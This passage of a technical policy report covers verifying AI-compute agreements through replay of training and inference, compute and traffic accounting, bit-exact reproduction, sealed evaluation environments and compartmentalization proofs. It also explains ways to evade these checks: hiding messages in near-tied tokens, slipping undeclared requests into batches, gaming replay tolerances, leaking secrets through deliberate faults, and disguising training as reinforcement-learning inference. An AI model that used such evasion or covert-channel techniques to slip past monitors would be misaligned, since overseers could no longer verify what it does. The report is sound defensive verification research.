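Partial replay is also useful to commercial auditors. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a paper on checking bills for AI services, lists AFTUNE, a system that audits training and inference afterwards by checking sampled blocks of each. AFTUNE runs these checks inside a processor's protected area, so it has the same trust problem as confidential computing.

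#### How often to save a checkpoint

Training segments take much more computing to check than chatbot answers do. If a training run lasts 90 days and the evaluation environment has 1 percent as many chips, each hour of training takes 100 hours to repeat, so the environment can check only about 22 one-hour segments before the run ends. Shorter segments allow more checks, but the prover has to store more checkpoints. The table assumes a model with a trillion weights of 2 bytes each and the same drive price as before.

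| Time between checkpoints | Storage for the run | Segments checked | Share ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.3 PB ($0.2 million) | 22 | above 13% |
| 10 minutes | 26 PB ($1.2 million) | 130 | above 2.3% |
| 1 minute | 259 PB ($11.7 million) | 1,296 | above 0.23% |

These figures underestimate the storage needed, because continuing a run exactly also requires saving the training software's running averages, which can make a checkpoint several times larger. Saving a checkpoint every minute could also slow training.

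The prover could commit to a hash every minute but save only one checkpoint an hour, and recreate the others when the verifier asks for them. Recreating each one would take half an hour on average, using the full training cluster. For 1,296 challenges, this would take 27 days, or 30 percent of the run, so storing the checkpoints would almost certainly be cheaper. Limiting replay to 1 percent of the compute therefore gives much weaker assurance for a large training run than for inference, unless the prover saves checkpoints very often.

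### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

A successful replay shows that the prover did the work it declared, but not that it did nothing else. To look for hidden work, the verifier can use compute accounting, which compares a data center's computing power with the amount its declared work needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry of everything the chips did. The verifier would check the registry partly by replaying some of the work, and the prover would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

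*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to total each customer's computing from logs and billing records:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the work achieves. At 40 percent utilization, a pod of 256 H100s performs about 2.7 × 10^23 operations in 30 days, which is about 85 percent of the operations used to train GPT-3. A customer could still avoid detection by splitting the work among several cloud companies, so the companies would need to share their figures.

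Utilization is the hardest part to verify. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. Suppose the verifier assumes 40 percent for a fleet of 200,000 chips, but the prover has secretly reached 50 percent. The declared work then takes only 80 percent of the expected time, which leaves the prover the equivalent of 40,000 chips for hidden work. If the verifier assumes 50 percent instead, an honest prover who reaches only 40 percent can't account for a fifth of its chip-hours. This kind of accounting is far less precise than random checks of inference, which can rule out violations equivalent to 200 chips in the same fleet. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help an honest prover reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

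Measuring electricity use is a possible alternative, but the number of operations per watt depends on the type of calculation, the chip's speed and its cooling. Training software also repeats some calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the declared work strictly needs.

The prover can also exaggerate how much work it did, by declaring the same job twice or by adding calculations to its code that it never ran. Baker and colleagues think the added calculations are harder to detect than the duplicate jobs. The prover also has to explain work unrelated to AI. A physics simulation can save checkpoints as a training run does, and the verifier can check a drug-screening program by repeating its analysis of a few candidates.

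Cankaya and colleagues propose accounting for the traffic instead of the chips' time. They argue that if declared work explains everything that entered or left the cluster, the verifier can conclude that the cluster did no undeclared work. This avoids the uncertainty about utilization, but it works only if the taps capture all the traffic and if undeclared work has to communicate with the outside.

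### How long can checking wait?

Even a quick check comes too late to prevent some violations. A chatbot's answer reaches its user in seconds, so a replay can expose a covert influence campaign but can't stop the messages that caught the verifier's attention. Training leaves more time to intervene because a model is most valuable near the end of its training run. A verifier that replays segments every week may discover a forbidden 90-day run with most of the training still to be done.

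Shavit's calculation is for finding evidence of a violation within 30 days after a run ends, and it covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit. A copy of the weights saved before the run passed the limit is not evidence of a violation, because the prover could have stopped there. Inspectors can catch violations earlier by looking for smaller runs, but they then have to examine more chips. The delay is serious because, as Shavit points out, someone can copy a finished model without leaving a trace, so destroying the original or closing the data center would not undo the violation.

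Sensors can react much sooner. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU. They fitted a model to the current during permitted work, then hid training among periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, sensors on each of 200,000 GPUs would raise about 23,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of permitted work, because if the operator secretly runs training while the researchers make the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. A sensor like this might be most useful for choosing which stored records to challenge first, since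 a replay could then show whether the alarm was real.

An advantage of waiting is that the verifier can examine old records again with better software. Cankaya argues that this makes cheating riskier, since a prover would have to guess what software will be able to recognize several years from now. Re-examination should help most with forbidden uses of approved models, which are hard to define and easy to disguise. It works only if the prover still has the data. At the prices above, keeping Colossus 1's answers exactly as sent for five years would cost more than 5 percent of the price of the site, while keeping them as bare text would cost about 0.1 percent.

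#### Retention and privacy

Long retention may also conflict with privacy law and with promises to customers. Prompts can contain medical records or government secrets. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers a "zero data retention" option. The evaluation environment is meant to keep such data from the verifier, but it doesn't protect customers if someone breaks into the prover's archive.

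Baker and colleagues suggest several compromises. Large customers could store their own data and provide it when asked, and small customers could just declare that their use was permitted. The prover could keep the data in the customer's own country, or delete it after a few days if the checks found no problem. Deleting it that soon would make it impossible to recheck old records later with better software.

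Another option is to store only a sample. The verifier would pick hashes at random soon after they arrived, without seeing the data, and the prover would keep the matching traffic and delete the rest. If the verifier picked one record in 1,000, the site would store about 6.5 terabytes of answers a day, on drives costing less than $300. Random checks would work as well as before, as long as the sample was large enough. But if a whistleblower later reported a violation on a particular day, the prover would already have deleted 99.9 percent of that day's traffic.

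## How exactly can a computation be repeated, and at what cost?

Replaying a computation can expose a forbidden model only if the approved model reliably reproduces its own recorded answers. But the same model and prompt can give slightly different numbers between runs, and sometimes different words. If the verifier has to allow for such differences, a dishonest prover can pass off a forbidden model's output as normal variation.

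### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again.
- If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A model adds up thousands of products to get each of its intermediate numbers, and a GPU splits every sum among many circuits that work at the same time. The order in which the GPU combines their results depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size changes with demand, so the intermediate numbers computed for one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

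*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a paper on checking the text databases that models search, found that repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical values. Changing the batch size altered the values slightly, by up to about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision.

When two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software. The runs produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the token with the highest score.

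Most services also choose tokens partly at random. This is easier to handle than rounding differences, because the random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed. If the prover records the seed, the verifier can repeat the same random choices, and only the rounding differences remain.

### Accepting answers that are close enough

Karvonen and colleagues designed a test, Token-DiFR, that tolerates small differences caused by rounding and checks for larger ones. The verifier runs the declared model over the recorded answer, using the recorded seed. At each position, it compares the score of the token it would have chosen with the score of the token the prover sent. The gap is zero if the tokens match, and small if rounding changed the choice between tokens with nearly equal scores. A different model or different settings should produce more and larger gaps, so the verifier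 averages the gaps over many tokens.

The experiments covered three models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights, each answering 2,000 prompts. The researchers changed the type of chip, the number of chips and the software to produce the variation that can occur without cheating. They then deliberately introduced violations, such as using the wrong seed or compressing the weights to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly worse.

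The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, a score of 0.5 means the test did no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it separated honest from dishonest answers perfectly.

| Tokens examined together | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit working memory | Slightly more random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
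| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

None of the tests replaced the model with an entirely different one, but that should be easier to detect than replacing it with a compressed copy.

The test needs many tokens because most tokens match even when the prover cheats. For this model, the 4-bit version chose the same token as the verifier 93 percent of the time, while honest setups running the same software on different chips did so 97 to 98 percent of the time. An answer of a few hundred tokens is therefore enough to detect 4-bit weights but not a subtler change. Pooling several answers helps if the prover changes the settings for everyone, but much less if it cheats on only one answer in a thousand, because the other 999 dilute the evidence.

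Output from an honest prover can also match the verifier's less often than output from a cheating one. With this model, one widely used program, run honestly, matched only 95 percent of the verifier's tokens, slightly fewer than the 96 percent matched by the cheating version with 8-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison. When the prover and verifier used the same chips and software, the test detected every violation within a few thousand tokens, including the change in randomness that it had missed completely in the mixed setting.

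An agreement would therefore have to specify the software as well as the model. In a trial of five public services offering the same Llama model, for example, two diverged from the reference partly because they put an older set of standing instructions before each prompt. The older instructions were probably harmless, but no one could tell that from the scores alone.

#### Fingerprints from inside the model

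A second test, Activation-DiFR, compares some of the intermediate numbers that the prover and the verifier each get from running the model. The prover compresses the thousands of numbers computed for each token into a short fingerprint. The verifier computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two, which reflects how far apart the original numbers are. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to identify 4-bit weights perfectly, compared with about 1,000 for Token-DiFR.

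The prover has to store the fingerprints. Fingerprints that could detect 8-bit working memory almost perfectly took up 0.375 bytes per token when both parties used the same type of chip, and 30 bytes when they used different types. A site the size of Colossus 1 would store about 10 terabytes of fingerprints a day with matching chips and 780 terabytes with different ones, compared with about 100 terabytes for the answers as bare text. Using matching chips in the evaluation environment would therefore save a great deal of storage.

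Fingerprints can't replace the test on tokens, because they prove only that the model processed a text, not that the model generated it. A prover could write any text, run the approved model over it and record valid fingerprints.

Neither test covers speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the prover record what happened to each drafted token so that the verifier can replay both models, but they have not tested this.

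### Recording the conditions for an exact match

A prover who knows how large a tolerance is can exploit it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists three ways: hiding messages in the choice between near-tied tokens, changing the software without reporting it, and adding undeclared requests to a batch.

Undeclared requests are especially relevant to an agreement because they are undeclared use of the chips. In Cankaya's tests, replaying work from one generation of chip on another revealed which compression format the prover had used, with a signal 21 to 27 times as strong as the difference between the chips. Changes in batch size gave a signal only 1.03 to 1.08 times that difference, which is too weak to detect. A verifier who accepts approximate matches could therefore miss extra requests that were added to a batch.

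Cankaya argues that the differences are mostly predictable. GPUs rarely add numbers in a truly random order. They follow fixed rules, so the same conditions give the same rounding errors. To repeat a computation exactly, the verifier needs to know:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the prover used
- how the prover divided the model among its chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
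- the batch size at each forward pass.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one whole number per forward pass. If a server reads new prompts and writes answers in the same pass, the prover also has to record each request's stage and length.

Cankaya tested models from five developers with ordinary, unmodified software. When the listed conditions stayed the same, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type rented from different companies. An H100 and an H200, which belong to the same generation, also agreed, but chips from different generations did not. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result.

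The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to whole numbers. Their software let many circuits add to the same total in whatever order they finished, so even identical runs gave different results. Switching one of these models to different standard software solved the problem.

#### Imitating a GPU without one

The verifier may not have the same chips as the prover, especially if export controls restrict their sale. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates a GPU's rounding. For one layer of a small model, it reproduced all roughly 71 million intermediate values in the attention step, which relates each word to the words before it. It also reproduced a forward pass through all 36 layers for prompts of 32 and 250 tokens.

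The program failed in one case, a 100-token prompt on an H100. There, 38 percent of the values in one step were wrong because Nvidia's software had switched to a secret method of dividing up the work. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens. The program handles only Nvidia chips and models that use all their weights for every token, whereas most leading models use only some. Cankaya expects it could handle those models too, since they use the same kinds of arithmetic.

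Imitation is slow, but random sampling keeps the total small. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and a verifier that checks 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens:

operations = 2 × weights used per token × number of tokens

This comes to 3.8 × 10^18 operations a day, which about three large server processors could handle. In a pessimistic case, the verifier checks 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, which Cankaya says would take about 275 processors. Imitating the rounding multiplies both processor counts by at least ten.

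The lower estimate assumes that the processors reach 60 percent of their theoretical speed, while the higher one is correct only if they reach 100 percent. At 60 percent, the higher estimate would be about 460 processors, so the full range is roughly 30 to 4,600. At $15,000 each, they would cost between $450,000 and $69 million, or 0.005 to 0.7 percent of the price of Colossus 1.

Checking these 3,200 requests may also give less assurance than checking 3,200 independent ones, because they come from only 50 batches of 64. If violations make up 0.1 percent of all requests and are scattered at random, checking 3,200 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. But a prover could group its forbidden requests in the same batches. The verifier would then have only 50 independent draws and about a 5 percent chance of finding a violation. Taking one request from each of 3,200 batches would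 improve the odds, although reproducing each batch size might then take more work.

### Software that always adds in the same order

The prover could instead run software whose results don't depend on the batch size. Cankaya writes that Thinking Machines Lab's version reduces output by about 20 percent, while DeepSeek claims in its own technical report that the software behind its V4 models adds minimal overhead.

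The difference between these figures matters far more than the price of the taps. At the lower revenue estimate of $67,000 a day, a 20 percent loss of output from a fully occupied 256-chip pod would cost about $4.9 million a year, or about half the pod's purchase price. Restoring the lost output would take 25 percent more chips, which exceeds even the 20 percent that Petrie and Aarne would allow with high-level political support.

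Software of this kind also removes evidence. If batch size no longer affects the numbers, the verifier can't use them to check whether the prover reported the batch size truthfully. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require software that leaves traces of whatever the verifier wants to know.

#### Matching results across different chips

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gets the same results from different types of chip. Its software, RepOps, calculates many sums at once but adds the terms within each sum in a fixed order, which leaves some of the GPU's circuits idle.

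| Task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
| Training, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Inference, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| Fine-tuning, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |
| Training, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 374% |

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model. With an overhead of 98 percent, the prover would need nearly twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time. The true overhead would probably be higher, because the comparison is with ordinary software at 32-bit precision, and companies usually run large models at lower precision to save time. RepOps also worked only on a single GPU. For these reasons, a prover is unlikely to use it across its whole fleet.

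Arun and colleagues built RepOps for settling disputes, where a large overhead matters less. A customer gives the same job to two companies. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes to find the first training step where the companies disagree, then the first operation in that step where they disagree. The referee repeats only that operation. If the companies save 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, they have to repeat less than 6 percent of the job.

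In an evaluation environment, the two parties could settle disagreements between their computers in a similar way. The method identifies the wrong result as long as at least one party is honest, but if both are wrong, the referee may accept a false result.

Another approach is to calculate at higher precision and record which way each doubtful number was rounded. Arun and colleagues report that other researchers had earlier done this for GPT-2, adding 20 to 40 percent to the training time. The record took 18 megabytes per training step for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

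Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the total is the same in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) presents software that uses whole numbers to give identical results on a CPU and a GPU. For a model that outlines objects in pictures, all 65,536 pixels of the output matched those from the ordinary version. The paper compares the software's speed only with that of a slower version of the same software, so its speed relative to ordinary inference is unknown.

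Training is harder to repeat exactly. Some common training software lets circuits add their results in whatever order they finish. Alternatives exist, and according to Cankaya the leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. But Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, and those of Arun and colleagues covered training on one GPU, so neither shows that a verifier could exactly repeat a segment of a run spread over thousands of chips.

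### Why checking an answer can cost less than writing it

A model generates one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again at every step, and it spends much of its time idle while they load. A verifier already has the complete answer, so it can process all the tokens in one forward pass, reading the weights once and calculating which token the model would have chosen at every position.

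Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this makes processing a token three to five times as fast. DeepSeek's figures for its own service support this estimate. Each server read about 73,700 prompt tokens a second or wrote about 14,800 answer tokens, a ratio of five to one. The prompt figure includes tokens the server had already processed for an earlier request and could fetch from storage. If half the prompt tokens were fetched this way, the server processed only about 36,900 a second, and the ratio falls to 2.5 to one.

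The verifier saves only on the answer, since the original server also read the prompt in one pass. The total saving therefore depends on how long the answer is relative to the prompt. Cankaya cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, showing that the average prompt is about 5,400 tokens and the average answer about 600.

At DeepSeek's speeds, a server takes 73 milliseconds to read 5,400 tokens and 41 milliseconds to write 600, for a total of 114 milliseconds. Replaying all 6,000 in one pass takes 81 milliseconds if the verifier can reuse stored text as often as the prover did. If it has to process everything from the beginning, the replay takes 163 milliseconds, which is longer than the original computation.

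The share of the fleet needed for checking follows from these times:

share of fleet = sampling rate × cost of replay ÷ cost of answering

The table applies this to a fleet of 200,000 chips and a sampling rate of 1 percent. The lower figure in each range is for a verifier that can reuse stored text, and the higher figure is for one that can't.

| Request | Replay cost, as a share of answering | Share of fleet | Chips |
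|---|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt, 1,000-token answer | 22% to 43% | 0.2% to 0.4% | 430 to 870 |
| 5,400-token prompt, 600-token answer | 72% to 143% | 0.7% to 1.4% | 1,430 to 2,860 |

Most purposes require sampling far less than 1 percent of requests. Checking 3,000 average requests a day would take one eight-chip server four to eight minutes, and would be enough to detect violations with 95 percent confidence if they made up 0.1 percent of requests. An evaluation environment with 0.1 percent of the fleet's chips could check about 13 million requests a day, even if each replay took the most computation listed in the table. Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit a verifier that samples inference.

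Exact replay may not be able to use the shortcut of processing a whole answer at once. The sums have a different shape than when the model writes the answer token by token, so the rounding differs too. When Cankaya replayed written answers in a single pass on the same type of chip, he could learn nothing about the original batch size from the result. To match every bit, the verifier would have to reproduce the original steps one by one.

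On a GPU, this means giving up the saving and perhaps also filling the rest of each batch. The verifier might be able to fill it with other sampled requests instead of the original ones, because the filler's content has no effect. Even if each exact check took ten times as much computation as answering the request, one eight-chip server would finish 3,000 of them in about an hour.

### How much information can the remaining differences carry?

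Cankaya and colleagues' 2026 proposal to account for all of a cluster's traffic assumes that declared work can explain everything that leaves the cluster. If replay is only approximate, part of every answer remains unexplained, and the prover could use that part to send messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to limit this unexplained part.

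Suppose the verifier would accept either of two tokens at some point in an answer. The prover can send one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, which conveys one bit. A choice of four acceptable tokens conveys two bits. If only one token is acceptable, the prover can convey nothing without risking detection. The limit for a whole answer is the sum over all its tokens:

hidden bits ≤ log₂(choices for token 1) + log₂(choices for token 2) + …

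The limit does not depend on how clever the code is, so the verifier doesn't have to guess which method the prover might use.

Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2 percent of positions in an answer. If two tokens were acceptable at each of these positions, a prover could send an average of 0.02 bits per token. A prover free to choose any of 130,000 tokens each time could send 17 bits per token.

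Their practical test, which used 500 real chat prompts and four models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, was somewhat less precise. About 0.1 percent of honestly chosen tokens from the largest model received the worst possible score, so a strict limit would have caused many false alarms. The researchers therefore added a middle category for tokens that scored badly but were still among the model's top few candidates. With eight candidates, such a token can carry at most three bits of information.

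With this change, the test limited hidden information from the largest model to less than 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry, so stealing the model's weights through its answers would take more than 200 times as long. The false-alarm rate is 1 percent in the abstract but 0.01 percent in the introduction. If the rate applies to single tokens, an average answer of 600 tokens would contain six false alarms at 1 percent, while only about one answer in 17 would contain any at 0.01 percent.

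#### From one answer to a whole site

The table shows how long the prover would need, under these limits, to send out 2 terabytes if it used every answer. That is the size of a model with a trillion 2-byte weights. The table covers one pod that writes 385,000 tokens a second and the roughly 780 such pods in Colossus 1.

| How well the verifier can predict each token | Hidden bits per token | Hidden data from one pod, per day | 2 TB from one pod | 2 TB from the whole site |
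|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 17 | 71 GB | 28 days | 52 minutes |
| Within 0.5% of free choice | 0.085 | 350 MB | 15 years | 7 days |
| Two choices for 2% of tokens | 0.02 | 83 MB | 66 years | 31 days |
| Exactly | 0 | none | never | never |

Better prediction tightens the limit. If the verifier could halve the number of open choices, it would halve the hidden information. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server could reduce these choices with little overhead by always picking the token that comes first in the alphabet when several are almost tied.

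A limit that looks strict for one pod can still let a lot of data leave a large site. But in an agreement between states, the prover already owns the weights and does not need to smuggle them out of its own data center. It would more likely use the channel to run a hidden service or coordinate a hidden training run. At 0.5 percent, a pod could send out about 1,000 hidden tokens a second as bare text, or 0.3 percent of its declared output. That is enough for a small secret chatbot service but far too little for ordinary training across pods, since the links between pods can carry about 6 billion times as much.

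The limit also depends on conditions that are harder to guarantee in a treaty. Rinberg and colleagues wanted to protect a company from an intruder in its servers, so they assumed that the company keeps accurate logs and that nobody has tampered with its verification server. They also assumed that every answer belongs to a genuine request and that nobody can predict which answers the verifier will check.

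A government acting as prover could write its own requests and look for prompts that leave many near-ties. If it could also choose the seed, it could try several and send whichever answer carried its message. To prevent this, the parties would have to choose the seed jointly before the prover saw the result. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how many near-ties a determined attacker could create, so the 2 percent figure fits ordinary chats better than adversarial ones.

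## Who can do the recomputing without leaking secrets, and what does that add?

To replay an answer, a computer needs the model's weights, the prover's code and the customer's messages in readable form. A verifier who controlled that computer could steal all three, and a prover who controlled it could program it to report a match every time. Sharing the computer would not be enough, because each of the two governments would suspect the other of having sabotaged the chips.

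Companies have an answer to a milder version of this problem. AFTUNE, the auditing system presented in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), repeats parts of a finished computation inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. The customer chooses which parts to repeat, such as certain layers over certain training steps, but never sees the weights.

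Both sides have to trust the chip maker, which is the main weakness here, as in confidential computing generally. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip uses them to sign its reports, and the chip maker publishes certificates for verifying the signatures. If the secrets leak, nobody can rely on the reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates enclaves on AI chips as needing more research before governments could depend on them.

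Rival states have three other options. Each side can run its own computers in a sealed room, the prover can do the replay under limits that the verifier enforces from outside, or the prover can supply a mathematical proof instead of a replay.

### Three computers that have to agree

Cankaya prefers a sealed room inside the prover's data center with at least three small clusters. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. The clusters come from different supply chains and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. Fiber splitters send every cluster the same inputs, and a result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree on it. To get a false pass, a dishonest prover would have to corrupt both the verifier's cluster and the third party's.

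Replaying a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to check fully. Cankaya therefore divides each party's cluster in two. Ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts do the heavy calculation, while a much simpler computer that the party does trust gives them instructions and compares the results. For example, if the challenge concerns a chatbot's summary of a contract, the simple computer sends the AI chips the contract and the model but withholds the summary the user received. Sabotaged chips therefore can't copy the summary and can match it only by doing the calculation.

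The prover mainly worries that the verifier's cluster will leak secrets, so all outgoing messages pass through a relay that the prover controls. The relay converts the light signal to electricity and back, which removes any information hidden in the light. It can also send messages on at random times to remove any information hidden in their timing. The verifier's cluster gets a copy of the relayed signal to confirm that the prover hasn't altered the messages.

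Signals can also escape as radio waves or through the power supply. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than a few kilobits a second is easier than eliminating them. At 1 kilobit a second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, but a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would take four minutes. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter protection around the evaluation environment than around the prover's other servers.

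The verifier's cluster could also leak secrets through deliberate faults, as explained earlier. Suppose the parties tolerate three faults in 3,000 checks a day. At one bit per fault, stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take 85 days. But if the verifier learns which checks failed, the choice of three out of 3,000 carries about 32 bits, so it would take only eight days. Reporting only the number of faults each day would reduce the leak to 2 bits a day, though the parties would then need another way to decide which failures to investigate.

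### The nuclear precedent

Arms control engineers have built similar systems for inspecting nuclear warheads. Radiation measurements can confirm that a warhead is genuine, but they can also reveal secrets about its design. An "information barrier" analyzes the measurements and shows inspectors only the conclusion.

Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can fully inspect, and gives inspectors a go or no-go answer. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

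An AI evaluation environment would release an equally short answer, but its work would be far more complicated, because it would have to run models with perhaps a trillion weights and accept new screening programs as the rules changed. Cankaya cites a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. CIVET and TRIS are good precedents for limiting what inspectors see, but they are weaker evidence that rivals could trust the equipment used to evaluate an AI model. Cankaya therefore asks each side to trust only its own cluster.

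Computer scientists have tested some of the other parts. In TrustGuard, a small "sentry" checks the work of an untrusted processor and holds back any output that fails. The prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, but everyone has to trust its single sentry. SAFER PATH spreads a computation over many untrusted processors. Its prototype used 30 identical processors on a single chip, so it did not test whether mixing different processors protects against a shared flaw.

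Cankaya expects that engineers could build most of the evaluation environment quickly from ordinary parts, though the simple trusted computers may need custom FPGAs. Cankaya has not settled how to install each party's equipment, supply it with power or load new programs securely.

### What three racks cost

Cankaya says the environment may be as small as three server racks. If each were a full rack of 72 AI chips, the three would cost about $10 million at Colossus 1's price per chip, whatever the size of the site.

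| Racks at the site | AI chips | Price of the site | Three more racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | about 200,000 | $9.4 billion | 0.1% |
| 280 | about 20,000 | $940 million | 1.1% |
| 28 | about 2,000 | $94 million | 10.7% |

For the smallest site, the evaluation environment alone would exceed the 10 percent that Cankaya thinks companies and governments would accept for the whole retrofit. Sites this small still matter because Baker and colleagues want oversight to begin at thousands of chips.

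Three full racks are more than most inference checks need. All three repeat the same work, so together they can check only as many requests as one, but at DeepSeek's speeds one rack's worth of chips could replay about 4.8 million average requests a day. One eight-chip server for each party could handle 3,000 requests, and the three servers would cost about $1.1 million, or 1.2 percent of the price of the 28-rack site.

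Memory is a more serious constraint than speed. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so each party would need four servers to hold a 2-terabyte model. Twelve servers, enough for three parties, would cost about $4.5 million, or 4.8 percent of the price of the small site. A smaller environment could load the model in pieces but would be much slower.

Duplicating the replays increases the hardware needed to check training. The earlier estimate, that an environment with 1 percent of the chips could replay about 22 one-hour segments of a 90-day run, assumed each segment was replayed once. If three clusters each replay the same segments, the same number of checks would take 3 percent of the chips.

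The cost of guards doesn't shrink with the amount of hardware. At the earlier estimate of $500,000 a year, one guard post would cost $2 million over four years, or about 2 percent of the price of the small site.

Several small sites could share an environment, but weights and customers' messages would then have to leave the buildings that protect them. The volume of data would be manageable, since the text and packaging of 3,000 average requests come to only about half a gigabyte. Separate environments also carry a risk, because each is another place where secrets could escape. If the world's 15 million H100 equivalents were spread over sites of 20,000 chips, with one environment per site, there would be 750 environments to guard, and the equipment would cost about $7.5 billion.

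### Replay on the prover's own machines

The prover could avoid exposing its secrets by doing the replay itself. The verifier would not see the model, the code or the messages. It could only check what it can observe from outside, such as how much data enters and leaves the replay server and how long the work takes.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from 2026, proposes a way to tell inference from frontier training on this basis. The idea is to divide a data center's traffic into pairs, each made up of an input and the output that came from it. The work is "compartmentalized" if every pair meets three limits:

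- The input is no larger than a set size.
- The output is no larger than a set size.
- Getting from the input to the output takes no more than a set amount of computing.

Every pair also starts from the same frozen copy of the model and its code. A chatbot's answer depends only on that copy and the request, and a million-token request takes up about 2 megabytes, so inference can easily meet the limits.

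Training can't meet these conditions as easily. If a model learns from a trillion tokens, its final weights depend on all of them, so the input is about a million times the size of the request. The prover could try to present each training step as a separate pair, but each step continues from the one before, so the input would have to include the whole state of the training run. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, one of the paper's authors estimates this at 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the request. The paper argues that no data center could pass the test while carrying out a frontier training run, even with a training method designed for cheating.

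The replay server still has to be sealed off from the rest of the data center. Otherwise the prover could send it the recorded output, and the server could copy that instead of recomputing it. The taps help because they commit the prover to a set of inputs before the output leaves. The verifier also has to count the server's chips, because the limit on computing doesn't work if the server has more chips than the prover admits.

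One rack could be enough, because three clusters would not need to repeat the work. It would cost about $3.35 million, or 3.6 percent of the price of the 28-rack site. The equipment would also pose much less risk to the prover.

However, the verifier learns less. Limits on size and computing can't show whether the frozen model is on an approved list or whether someone is using it for a covert influence campaign. This kind of replay suits a pause on training better than a rule about how people use models.

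A developer could still train during a training pause by using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and then learns from the attempts that went well. Most of the computing may go into the attempts, which are ordinary inference and would pass the compartmentalization test. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, whose author spent about a week on the question, suggests that a developer could run the attempts on 95 percent of its chips under verification and secretly use the other 5 percent to update the model. The developer would have to load the updated weights back into the monitored machines to continue, so an agreement could slow this training by limiting how often new weights may be loaded.

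### Limiting traffic without any replay

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a method that doesn't need recomputation. Lucid points out that recomputation requires extra AI chips, repeatable software and a security arrangement that both sides trust, and considers the last the most important obstacle. Its method divides the data center into pods of 72 GPUs and limits each pod's outside traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, at least twice what Lucid expects inference to need. A router sends each request to a random pod, so pods working together on a hidden training run can't reliably reach one another.

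Lucid estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual. A run that normally uses 32,000 GPUs for three months would need 720,000 GPUs for about four years.

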